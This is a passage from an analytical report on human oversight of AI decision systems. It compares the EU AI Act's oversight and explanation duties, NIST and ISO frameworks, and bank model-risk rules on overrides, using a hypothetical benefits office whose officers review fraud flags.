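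Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people that they are subject to its use. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty goes further than the stop button in Article 14 because it specifies when use must stop.

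Corrêa and colleagues describe three tiers of overseers: the provider, the deployer and the individuals whom the deployer appoints. In their view, the Act makes the deployer a "mere executor" of measures chosen by the provider, which may know little about the workplace. For instance, the benefits office might want its officers to form their own view of a file before they see the flag, but it can't arrange this by itself if the company's screen shows the flag first. The Act doesn't require the two organisations to discuss this before the system is first used, although the provider may learn of it through later monitoring.

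Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Corrêa and colleagues infer from this that deployers should specify the overseers' tasks and test them, since nobody else can. The recommendation is sensible, but Article 26 does not require testing.

Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the May 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 27*, they include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must cover the people likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for governance and complaints, and how the deployer will implement human oversight. The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop.

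The benefits office might write that five trained officers review every flag and can clear any of them. It would have to update this description if it cut the team to four and let some flags through unchecked. But the description would still be accurate if the five officers only became less careful. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities may demand more. On that view, an authority could also ask for evidence of how often the officers were right.

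### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when an officer plays a real part in the decision.

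The usefulness of the right to an explanation under Article 86 will depend on what counts as meaningful. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If the office wrote that "the system flagged your claim and an officer confirmed it", the claimant would learn what part the system played but would have little to contest. If it wrote that the officer had counted the £900 as undeclared income, she could send proof of the loan. However, Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

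### When the duties begin

The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. Lawmakers explained the delay by pointing out that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The amended dates are as follows:

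- Articles 14, 26 and 27 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and public services.
- Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.
- Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.
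- If a high-risk system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption for existing systems applies to a system's type and model, so once a company has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline under the old conditions. The benefits office could therefore buy a system in 2029 that the company first sold in 2027, and neither the office nor the company would have to meet the oversight rules until August 2030.

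Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear which systems it covers for now, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems adds to the uncertainty because it refers to the whole Act. A claimant who asked for an explanation today might be told that the right doesn't yet cover the system.

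The Omnibus also weakened the general training duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, according to the European Parliament and Council. This makes Article 26's specific training requirement for overseers more important. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle whether the "support" that Article 26 requires for overseers includes time.

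### Who must prevent automation bias?

Article 14 refers to automation bias by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias. Their main criticism is that the Act places the explicit duty regarding this bias on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace.

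Psychologists have linked automation bias to features of the system, such as how a screen presents information, and to the person or workplace, including tiredness, training, workload and whether people must answer for their decisions. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but only the benefits office can decide how many files an officer must finish in a day.

The provider's duty is also weak if read literally. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which a company might try to do with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would be too little. They argue that a provider has to check whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also find it plausible that Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty, since overseers can hardly have the necessary training and support if nobody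 addresses a problem that the Act identifies. But Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a deployer could dispute this reading.

The Act's definition of misuse may offer another argument, because it includes uses that depart from the system's intended purpose as a result of foreseeable human behaviour. If a company sells its system as decision support and officers confirm every flag, they are arguably misusing it in a foreseeable way. The company would then have to design against that behaviour, not just warn about it.

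A focus on awareness also excludes some of the best remedies, such as hiding the model's role from reviewers, as DWP does. A provider that designed its system this way would have to argue that not all the abilities listed in Article 14 are "appropriate" for its overseers, since they couldn't interpret or override an output they never saw. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that other measures, such as a lighter workload, can also reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

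A provider might comply with the Act's provision on automation bias by encouraging overseers to doubt the system, but too much doubt could lead them to reject correct outputs. In the benefits office, 700 of the 1,000 flags are correct, and officers who cleared 100 of those would let 100 improper payments through. A suspicious loan officer could also harm an applicant by refusing a loan that the system had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate such mistakes because a person at least still makes the decision.

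### How anyone would prove a breach

Violating Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but an authority would first have to prove the violation. Awareness is a state of mind, and the authority can rarely tell from a single wrong decision what caused it. If an officer refuses the claim of the woman with the £900 deposit, the officer may have trusted the flag too much, or may have misread the bank statement and would have refused the claim even without the flag.

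Researchers usually address this problem with experiments. The office could take 100 files in which the system had flagged an entitled claimant, show the flag to one group of officers and hide it from a comparable group. If the first group refused 40 claims and the second refused 10, the flag would account for about 30 wrongful refusals, but nobody could tell which of the 40 those were. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such reconstructions to be too slow and expensive for most legal cases.

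They consider expert testimony the more practical option. A psychologist could examine the warnings that officers received, their working conditions and the time stamps on their decisions. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and an officer regularly finished in two, the expert would have good evidence of inattention. This would be stronger evidence about the office's arrangements than about any one claim, but Articles 14 and 26 regulate those arrangements.

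People sometimes also disagree about what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still find the selection fair after looking at the candidates, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. If she accepts the list, an authority would have trouble showing whether she deferred to the system or made a defensible judgement of her own.

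Complying with the AI Act wouldn't necessarily take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that a lender's decision could count as automated under Article 22 even when a trained loan officer with full authority makes it, if the officer draws strongly on a credit score.

Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with new findings. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper.

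### The draft standard on human oversight

Providers can expect more detailed instructions from *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is developing the relevant draft for Article 14, prEN 18229-3:2026.

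The German standards body DIN sells the draft but publishes its full table of contents for free in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not how strict its requirements are.

The draft divides oversight measures into three categories. The descriptions below are based on the categories' names and applied to the benefits office, so the draft's definitions may differ in detail. *Retrospective review* would mean examining decisions afterwards, for example by reopening a sample of confirmed flags. In *alert-triggered intervention*, the system would alert an officer when something unusual happened, such as a sudden doubling in the number of flags. *Continuous monitoring* would mean having someone watch the system as it runs, which suits a machine that can injure people within seconds better than an office that reviews 20 flags a week.

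Other clauses deal with the time available to react and with cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. One is headed "Overload and conflict", which suggests that the drafters considered overseers who have too much to do or who disagree with each other. Another covers the review of oversight assignments. Article 14 barely touches these organisational matters. The draft also has clauses on when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer and how much risk may remain if it does.

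The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14 and is close to what Laux and Ruschemeier wanted. Both clauses are probably short, since they and the next topic all begin on the same page. The test results would depend heavily on who does the testing and where. A software company could test its interface on volunteers before selling the product, but volunteers with plenty of time might perform much better than officers with a long queue.

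The draft standard treats *disregard*, *override*, *reverse* and *safe state transition* as separate functions, whereas Article 14 lists the first three together without defining them. In the benefits office, an officer might disregard a flag by deciding the claim from the other evidence, override it by changing "suspect" to "clear", and reverse it by restoring a payment that the system had already stopped. In a safe state, payments might continue while engineers repair the system. Software that recorded these actions separately would avoid the problem of the single "clear" button.

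The section on remote biometric identification is more specific. It includes technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed matches, as well as competence requirements and "independence mechanisms" for reviewers. An obvious mechanism would be to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. This section would not cover the benefits office's system, which doesn't identify anyone from biometric data.

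The British standards body BSI says on its page *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* that the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That would include an agency that builds a system for its own use, while an office that buys one would mostly encounter the standard through the product and its instructions.

The standard is still a draft. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. No result of this public enquiry appears to have come out by early December. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted a temporary measure for AI standards under which a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, leaving any comments for the next version. If the measure applies to this draft, the standard could arrive sooner, but the first edition would not reflect objections to, say, a weak clause on testing. The standard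 must also be cited in the Official Journal before it can give providers the presumption of compliance.

### The benefits office under the Act

The Act names several of the office's judgements. Article 14 mentions disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, as well as stopping the system, and Article 26 adds monitoring and suspension. Neither article distinguishes making an exception, as for the man in intensive care, from correcting an error. Neither mentions escalation or the choice of threshold.

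The Act is strongest on *assignment*. The office must assign oversight to particular people and make sure they have the authority to carry it out. This covers the officers who review flags, but it leaves open who may change the threshold. The company might set the threshold before delivery, and the office might then keep it for years without anyone deciding that it suits the office's caseload.

The rules on recording are more limited. The assessment under Article 27 describes the review procedure, and Article 26 requires the office to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but neither article requires an officer to record why she agreed or disagreed with a flag. Article 86 gives the office an indirect reason to record refusals, since the office may have to explain them later, but not cleared flags, since a claimant who receives her money has no adverse decision to ask about.

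The articles do not expressly require anyone to test whether the officers decide correctly. The company could show that its override button works, and the office could show that it has five trained officers and an up-to-date assessment, even if the officers had confirmed all 300 wrong flags. Reopening 50 randomly chosen cases would expose the problem, since about 15 of them would be wrong. The company could require this check in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the office to follow. But the check would take up the office's staff time, and a competitor could offer a similar system with less demanding instructions.

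## What NIST and ISO frameworks ask about human oversight

The EU's oversight rules will not apply to high-risk AI systems before December 2027, and many organisations fall outside them. An organisation that wants guidance now can use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US standards institute, or the standards that ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These documents cover almost every kind of AI system, so they discuss human reviewers in general terms.

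Suppose the benefits office adopts all of these documents, but one of its five officers confirms every flag ten seconds after opening it. She handles 200 flags a year, so her reviews take about 33 minutes in total, compared with 100 hours if she spent half an hour on each. If 30% of her flags are wrong, as in the office as a whole, 60 people a year lose payments that a proper review might have saved.

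### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions, which fit the benefits office as follows:

- Govern: the organisation sets its policies and responsibilities. The office decides who reviews flags and who answers for the system.
- Map: it studies a particular system in its setting. The office notes that a wrong flag can leave someone without rent money.
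- Measure: it tests the system and tracks the risks. The office finds out how many flags are wrong.
- Manage: it decides what to do about the risks, including those that appear once the system is in use. The office might raise the threshold or stop using the system.

The functions contain 19 categories, which NIST divides into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome for an organisation to achieve, such as having a way to inventory its AI systems. An organisation may pick the outcomes that suit it and ignore the rest. NIST also publishes a *Playbook* of suggested actions for each outcome, and users may adopt as many or as few as they like.

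### The outcomes that concern reviewers

Govern 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations" and for overseeing AI systems. A *human-AI configuration* is a way of dividing work between people and a system. An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full framework document, describes configurations ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system may decide alone, leave the decision to a human expert or give a human decision maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as those that improve video compression, may need no human oversight.

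In the Playbook entry for Govern 3.2, reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, NIST recommends distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use it. The officer who reviews flags is a user, while a manager who tracks the system's error rate is an overseer. The office could meet Govern 3.2 by describing both jobs on one page. The officer probably already knows that reviewing flags is her responsibility, so the page would tell her little about her own job.

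Map 3.4 covers "operator and practitioner proficiency". The organisation should define, assess and document how it makes sure that the people who work with a system understand how well it performs and how far to trust it. The office might ask its officers to pass a test on the system's weaknesses. The ten-second officer could correctly answer that the system can't tell a repaid loan from income, and still never open a bank statement. In the Playbook text on myctrl.tools, NIST acknowledges that "questions remain about how to configure humans and automation" for managing AI risks.

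Under Map 3.5, processes for human oversight should be "defined, assessed, and documented". A manager could assess them by confirming that the review procedure covers every step, or by reopening decided claims and counting the wrong flags that officers confirmed. Both would fit the wording, but only the second would give the manager any evidence of how officers perform. NIST's advice favours the second, since the Playbook entry on myctrl.tools calls it "of vital importance" to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight procedures before deploying a high-risk system. Before deployment, however, officers have no queue to clear, so an officer who spends half an hour on each file in a trial might spend ten seconds on each a year later.

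Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan with mechanisms for user feedback, incident response and "appeal and override", among other things. No other outcome mentions overrides by name. The Core doesn't define the term, so an override could mean setting aside one flag or taking control of the whole system. On either reading, the office could achieve this part of the outcome with a working button and an appeal form, even if the officer never pressed the button. A separate outcome, Manage 2.4, covers the decision to suspend use and calls for organisations to assign responsibility for replacing or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

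In its appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST comes closest to measuring what reviewers do. It warns that under certain conditions a person and a system together can make more biased decisions than either would alone, but says a well-organised team can outperform both. It also calls for more research on how much power and incentive people have to challenge a system, and adds that data on how often and why people overrule outputs "may be useful to collect and analyze".

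Such data would make the officer stand out, because she would have no overrides in 200 flags, while a colleague who made no mistakes would have about 60. But if all five officers worked as she does, every override rate would be zero, and a manager might conclude that the system was always right. NIST suggests the idea as a possible subject for research, and none of the 72 outcomes includes collecting the data.

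### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST has not yet replaced the 2023 version of its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now opens with a notice that a revision is in progress. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's regularly updated overview page on AI, still listed the framework under its old name on 30 September 2026. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), which compares the framework with another set of AI controls, still used the 2023 text in November.

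The revision began in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect human oversight because Govern 3.2, the framework's only outcome on roles in human-AI configurations, belongs to a category whose heading begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". The outcome mentions none of these subjects, so NIST could keep it under a different heading, but it would be lost if NIST deleted the whole category. NIST will update the Playbook after the framework, so the Playbook's more detailed advice on oversight may change as well.

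### ISO/IEC 42001 and the crosswalk

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2023). It is the only one of these documents that leads to a certificate. Several parts of the standard concern people, covering roles and responsibilities, competence and human resources, and the processes and objectives for using AI responsibly.

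The benefits office might respond with an organisation chart, a list of its officers' qualifications and a rule that a flag is only a reason to look into a claim. The officer who spends ten seconds on a flagged claim would appear on the chart and the list, and nobody could tell from reading the rule that she was breaking it.

NIST has published a *crosswalk* that matches the outcomes in its framework with related parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The rows on oversight include the following:

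| NIST outcome | Related parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern 3.2: roles in human-AI configurations and oversight | Competence; human resources; AI roles; processes for responsible design and development; objectives for responsible use; records of impact assessments |
| Map 3.4: operator proficiency | Competence; human resources |
| Map 3.5: processes for human oversight | Processes for responsible design and development; technical documentation; information for users |
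| Measure 1.2: effectiveness of existing controls | Verification and validation of the AI system; impact assessment |
| Measure 3.3: problem reports and appeals | Information for users; external reporting; communication of incidents |

In the crosswalk's row for Map 3.5, NIST matches oversight processes with the standard's sections on the design of the system and the documents that come with it. It leaves out the sections on operation and monitoring and on responsible use, which seem closer to an officer's daily work. A benefits office that relied on the crosswalk might look for human oversight in the software company's manual. The company could use the manual to tell officers to read the whole file before confirming a flag, but it would have no way of knowing whether they did.

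The crosswalk is only a rough guide. NIST gives clause B.3.2 the heading "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another, which suggests that nobody checked the table closely. The passages it matches can also cover the same subject without requiring the same thing. And the office could apply the standard's general clause on monitoring and measurement to its officers, even though NIST connects that clause mainly with the AI system's behaviour.

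### ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment

An *AI system impact assessment* is a study of how a system could affect individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42005, issued in May 2025, offers organisations that develop, provide or use AI guidance on when to carry out these assessments and what to write down (ISO/IEC, 2025).

None of the guidance's clauses mentions human oversight in its heading. Some headings sound relevant, such as those on allocating responsibilities, approval, and monitoring and review, but they belong to a chapter on running the assessment process. The office would use them to decide who writes the assessment and who signs it. The guidance also has a clause on thresholds, but these separate sensitive or restricted uses of AI from ordinary ones and don't set the score above which a claim is flagged.

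An assessor might also consider the officer under two other clauses, one on system failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and the other on measures to address harms. An experienced assessor might list careless confirmation of flags as a foreseeable misuse and propose regular checks of decided files, but a less experienced one might list "review by a trained officer" as the measure that protects claimants from wrong flags. The assessment would then treat the officer as the safeguard and give nobody a reason to check her work.

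### The draft ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight

ISO and IEC are also preparing a document specifically on this subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. Work began in August 2023, according to a project page from the German standards body DIN. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) went to a 12-week ballot of national standards bodies on 24 November 2025 and was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025), lists only the November 2025 draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

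The scope statement of ISO/IEC (2025) defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". This definition fits an engineer who watches a system and can shut it down, but it less clearly fits an officer who is deciding a claim. When she works out from a bank statement that a £900 deposit was a repaid loan, the system is only one of her sources. Overriding the system's flag could count as control, since she changes the result. But if she reads the file and agrees with the flag, she has used just as much judgement without controlling anything.

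The draft's origins may explain this emphasis, since it extends ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a technical specification on the *controllability* of automated AI systems, which is roughly whether someone can step in and change what a system is doing. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British website on AI standards, controllability matters because people can't fully explain how some AI systems work, so those systems may behave in ways that put users at risk. Control is an obvious answer to unpredictable behaviour, but the benefits office has a different problem. Its system may work exactly as designed and still produce a wrong result that the officer fails to notice.

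ISO/IEC 42105, which is not yet finished, will contain only guidance. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, contains requirements as well as guidance, according to its abstract on the standards website StandICT.

### The office's documents

The table gives one reasonable interpretation of what the benefits office might write to follow each of these documents.

| Framework | Documents | Would they expose the ten-second reviews? |
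|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Policy on roles; training and proficiency procedure; description and assessment of the review process; monitoring plan with appeals and overrides; reports on whether controls work | Only if the office chooses to time reviews, compare override rates or reopen decided files |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy; organisation chart; competence records; rules and objectives for responsible use; event logs; results of internal audits and management reviews | Possibly, if the logs show when she opened and confirmed each flag and somebody looks |
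| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment, with foreseeable misuse and protective measures; record of approval; later reviews | Only if the assessor treats careless confirmation as a risk and checks for it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Description of who monitors the system and who can intervene | Not by itself |

Appeals might also reveal her mistakes. Under Measure 3.3, the office should use appeals when it evaluates the system. Suppose 12 of the 60 people she wrongly refused appeal and win. The office would learn about those 12 wrong flags but not the other 48, and might ask the software company to retrain the system. Unless the office also recorded who confirmed each flag, it would not learn that one officer had confirmed them all.

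### Whether general clauses are enough

A defender of these frameworks could reply that they already cover the officer, because her job is a role and her reviews are a control on the system's mistakes. An office that followed Measure 1.2 would regularly assess whether its controls worked, and NIST explains that measuring AI risks includes tracking metrics for human-AI configurations. General wording is also practical, since a rule on how long to spend on each file would make no sense for video compression. On this view, an office that overlooks the officer has applied the framework badly.

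The frameworks leave room for good oversight. A conscientious manager could use them to justify timing reviews and reopening files, but a less conscientious one could apply Measure 1.2 only to technical controls, such as login restrictions. NIST tells Playbook users that what to measure depends on the purpose, audience and needs of the evaluation, which leaves the choice to the organisation. The Measure function's 22 outcomes include separate ones on privacy, security, fairness and the environmental impact of training models, but none on the quality of human review. Since the function covers those topics specifically, the need for generality doesn't fully explain why it leaves out reviewers.

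Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, separates process-based standards, which set out procedures for organisations to follow, from outcome-based standards, which set a level of performance and let organisations decide how to reach it. Schiff gives NIST's framework as an example of a process-based approach and lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for organisational processes.

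NIST describes its own framework as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". This doesn't contradict Schiff, because NIST uses "outcome" differently. In Govern 3.2, the outcome is that the office has a policy on roles. An outcome in Schiff's sense would be that officers catch a certain share of wrong flags.

Schiff argues that process-based standards are easier to verify but can lead to superficial compliance. Outcome-based standards give organisations more freedom but can be hard to audit and easy to game. If the office required officers to correct 90% of wrong flags, the ten-second officer could meet the target by clearing every flag. She would correct all 60 wrong flags but also clear the 140 correct ones. The office would need a second target for correct flags, and someone would have to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

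A framework could require measurement without setting a target. For example, a colleague could reopen 20 randomly chosen flags that the officer had confirmed, without seeing her decisions. At half an hour per file, this would take ten hours a year. About six of the 20 flags would be wrong, and the chance that the sample contained no wrong flags would be less than one in 1,000. A careful officer who had corrected 54 of her 60 wrong flags would have about one wrong flag in a sample of 20. The office would still have to decide how many errors were too many, but it could base that decision on figures.

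## Banking and public law: fields that already name the judgement

NIST and ISO let each organisation decide whether to check how well its reviewers perform. Bank regulators are more specific. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much to set aside for bad loans, and regulators have terms for when an employee departs from a model's output. In public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, judges have older rules for officials who leave their decisions to someone or something else.

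Banking and public law start from nearly opposite assumptions. A bank that often overrides a model should ask what is wrong with the model, whereas a public official who has discretion but never exercises it acts unlawfully.

### Overrides in American bank guidance

*Model risk* is the danger that a bank loses money or misreports its finances because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. US regulators issued guidance on it in April 2011, published by the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7 and by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as OCC (2011). According to the guidance, the people using virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output because of their own expert judgement. The guidance calls these cases overrides. Banks were to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved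 on the model, often meant that the model needed revision.

A bank learns more from tracking how loans approved by override perform than from the override rate alone. Suppose a credit model rejects 1,000 applicants and loan officers approve 100 of them anyway, an override rate of 10%. Suppose also that 5% of the bank's ordinary borrowers default. If 5 of the 100 default, the officers have found good customers whom the model missed. If 30 default, the officers would have done better to follow the model.

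*Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-score seller FICO, distinguishes *low-side* overrides, in which an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, from *high-side* overrides, in which she declines one who scored above it. High-side overrides are harder to check because a declined applicant has no loan to repay or default on, so the bank doesn't learn whether the officer was right. FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides consider approving a small portion of those applicants to see whether they repay. It also tells lenders to avoid vague reason codes such as "miscellaneous", which are as uninformative as the benefits office's "clear" button.

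On 17 April 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the earlier text for the banks the OCC supervises. The new guidance has no passage on overrides. It mentions *overlays*, which are adjustments to a model's output, as one possible response when a model stops performing well. It also advises banks to compare forecasts with real outcomes if a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement. This comparison tests the judgement of the people who built the model, not that of an officer who overrides it.

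The agencies attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and do not explain why they removed the passage on overrides. Banks may still keep override logs, but examiners can no longer cite guidance text that calls for them. The new guidance keeps the idea of *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative and agentic AI, and sets no enforceable standards.

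### Adjusting a loan-loss estimate

British guidance goes into more detail. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (*SS1/23*) in 2023. The guidance took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It uses the term *post-model adjustment* for any change to a model's output that makes up for risks the model does not adequately reflect. The term covers both overlays and overrides.

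A simple version of a loan-loss estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = amount lent × probability of default × share of the loan lost after a default

Suppose a bank has lent £200 million to small businesses. Its model predicts that 2% of the lending will default over the next year and that the bank will lose 40% of the amount that defaults. The expected loss is £200 million × 0.02 × 0.40, or £1.6 million.

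A quarter of that lending, £50 million, is to shops and cafés in one town, where the closure of the largest factory has just been announced. The model was trained on data from years when the factory was open, so it still predicts a 2% default rate there and a loss of £0.4 million. The bank's credit team thinks 6% is more realistic, which would mean a loss of £1.2 million. The team proposes adding the £0.8 million difference, which would bring the total estimate to £2.4 million.

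Under the PRA's principles, the team has to justify the adjustment in writing, explain how it calculated the figure and state when the bank should reduce or remove it. The team might propose removing the £0.8 million once the bank has retrained the model on post-closure data. If the model or the portfolio is material, senior management must support the adjustment and an approver at the appropriate level, such as a risk committee, must approve it. Reports to decision-makers show both £1.6 million and £2.4 million so that they can distinguish the team's judgement from the model's output.

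An independent reviewer also examines the adjustment, in more depth if it is large. She checks whether it is still relevant, whether the reasoning and data are sound, whether the result is plausible and what weakness in the model made it necessary. If the 6% came from a town that had lost a much larger employer, she might object that the comparison exaggerates the risk. The documentation must also include triggers for revalidating and repairing the model if the adjustment lasts too long, so a bank that makes the same adjustment every year has to consider whether the model is flawed.

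At the end of the year, the bank can compare both estimates with its actual loss. If it lost £1 million in the town, the model's estimate was £0.6 million too low and the adjusted one £0.2 million too high, so the adjustment helped. If it lost only £0.5 million, the model's estimate was closer. One year's result could be luck, and the PRA expects banks to analyse how their adjustments perform as part of ongoing monitoring.

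Each bank must name a senior manager who is responsible for its management of model risk, and that manager's formal statement of responsibilities must include this duty. The board's limits on model risk should include measures of how effectively the bank oversees the use of expert judgement. The AI frameworks don't provide for a comparable manager above the officers who review flags at the benefits office.

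The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) regards adjustments as an important risk-management tool, not only as signs of failure. It changed the principles to acknowledge this after consulting on them, according to *PS6/23*. But its definition of an adjustment assumes that the model has missed something, so it leaves out exceptions like the one for the man in intensive care. The PRA uses the word "exception" for something else, such as using a model without approval or outside its intended purpose.

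### Canada, Singapore and the Gulf

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply similar expectations to all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies from 1 May 2027. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* calls for model documentation that describes the role of expert judgement, including which experts took part and how they affected the output. Deployment procedures should cover overlays. OSFI also lists "excessive overrides" among the reasons to retire a model, so decisions about individual cases can lead an institution to stop using it. OSFI's *Backgrounder* explains that the guideline applies to all models, whatever the technology.

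OSFI does not define "excessive". Both OSFI and the old American guidance treat too many overrides as a warning sign, but neither treats too few that way, so the officer who confirms every flag in ten seconds would not trigger a warning. This matters less in a bank, because bad loans eventually show up as losses even if no employee objected to them.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect a year later. The November 2025 draft listed human oversight alongside fairness, testing and cybersecurity among the controls for an AI system's life cycle, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).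 The draft also covered generative AI and AI agents, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, while the American agencies left both out.

Financial institutions in Singapore must answer for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents.

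Two Gulf regulators have some of the clearest rules on overrides. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks that rate borrowers by expert judgement to spell out when officers may override a rating, how far they may change it and which officers may do so. Where a model produces the rating, the bank must identify who approves overrides and track their performance separately. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to document, justify and approve overrides and to report them as far up as the board. The risk-management function must review an override by a business department before it takes effect.

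The UAE's rule also forbids a bank to ignore an approved model's output on the grounds that it is commercially disappointing. This addresses a weakness in relying on staff to correct a model. As the OCC pointed out in 2011, people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. In the factory town example, a manager whose bonus depends on reported profit has a reason to resist the extra £0.8 million, but might readily have argued for an adjustment that lowered the estimate.

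### Discretion in public law

*Discretion* is a legal power to choose. If a statute requires officials to pay everyone who meets four conditions, an official has to establish the facts but then has no choice to make. If the statute instead allows her to pay someone in hardship, she has discretion. English courts have long held that an official may not surrender this choice to someone else.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the law gave the decision to the housing minister, but the agriculture minister had in effect made it.

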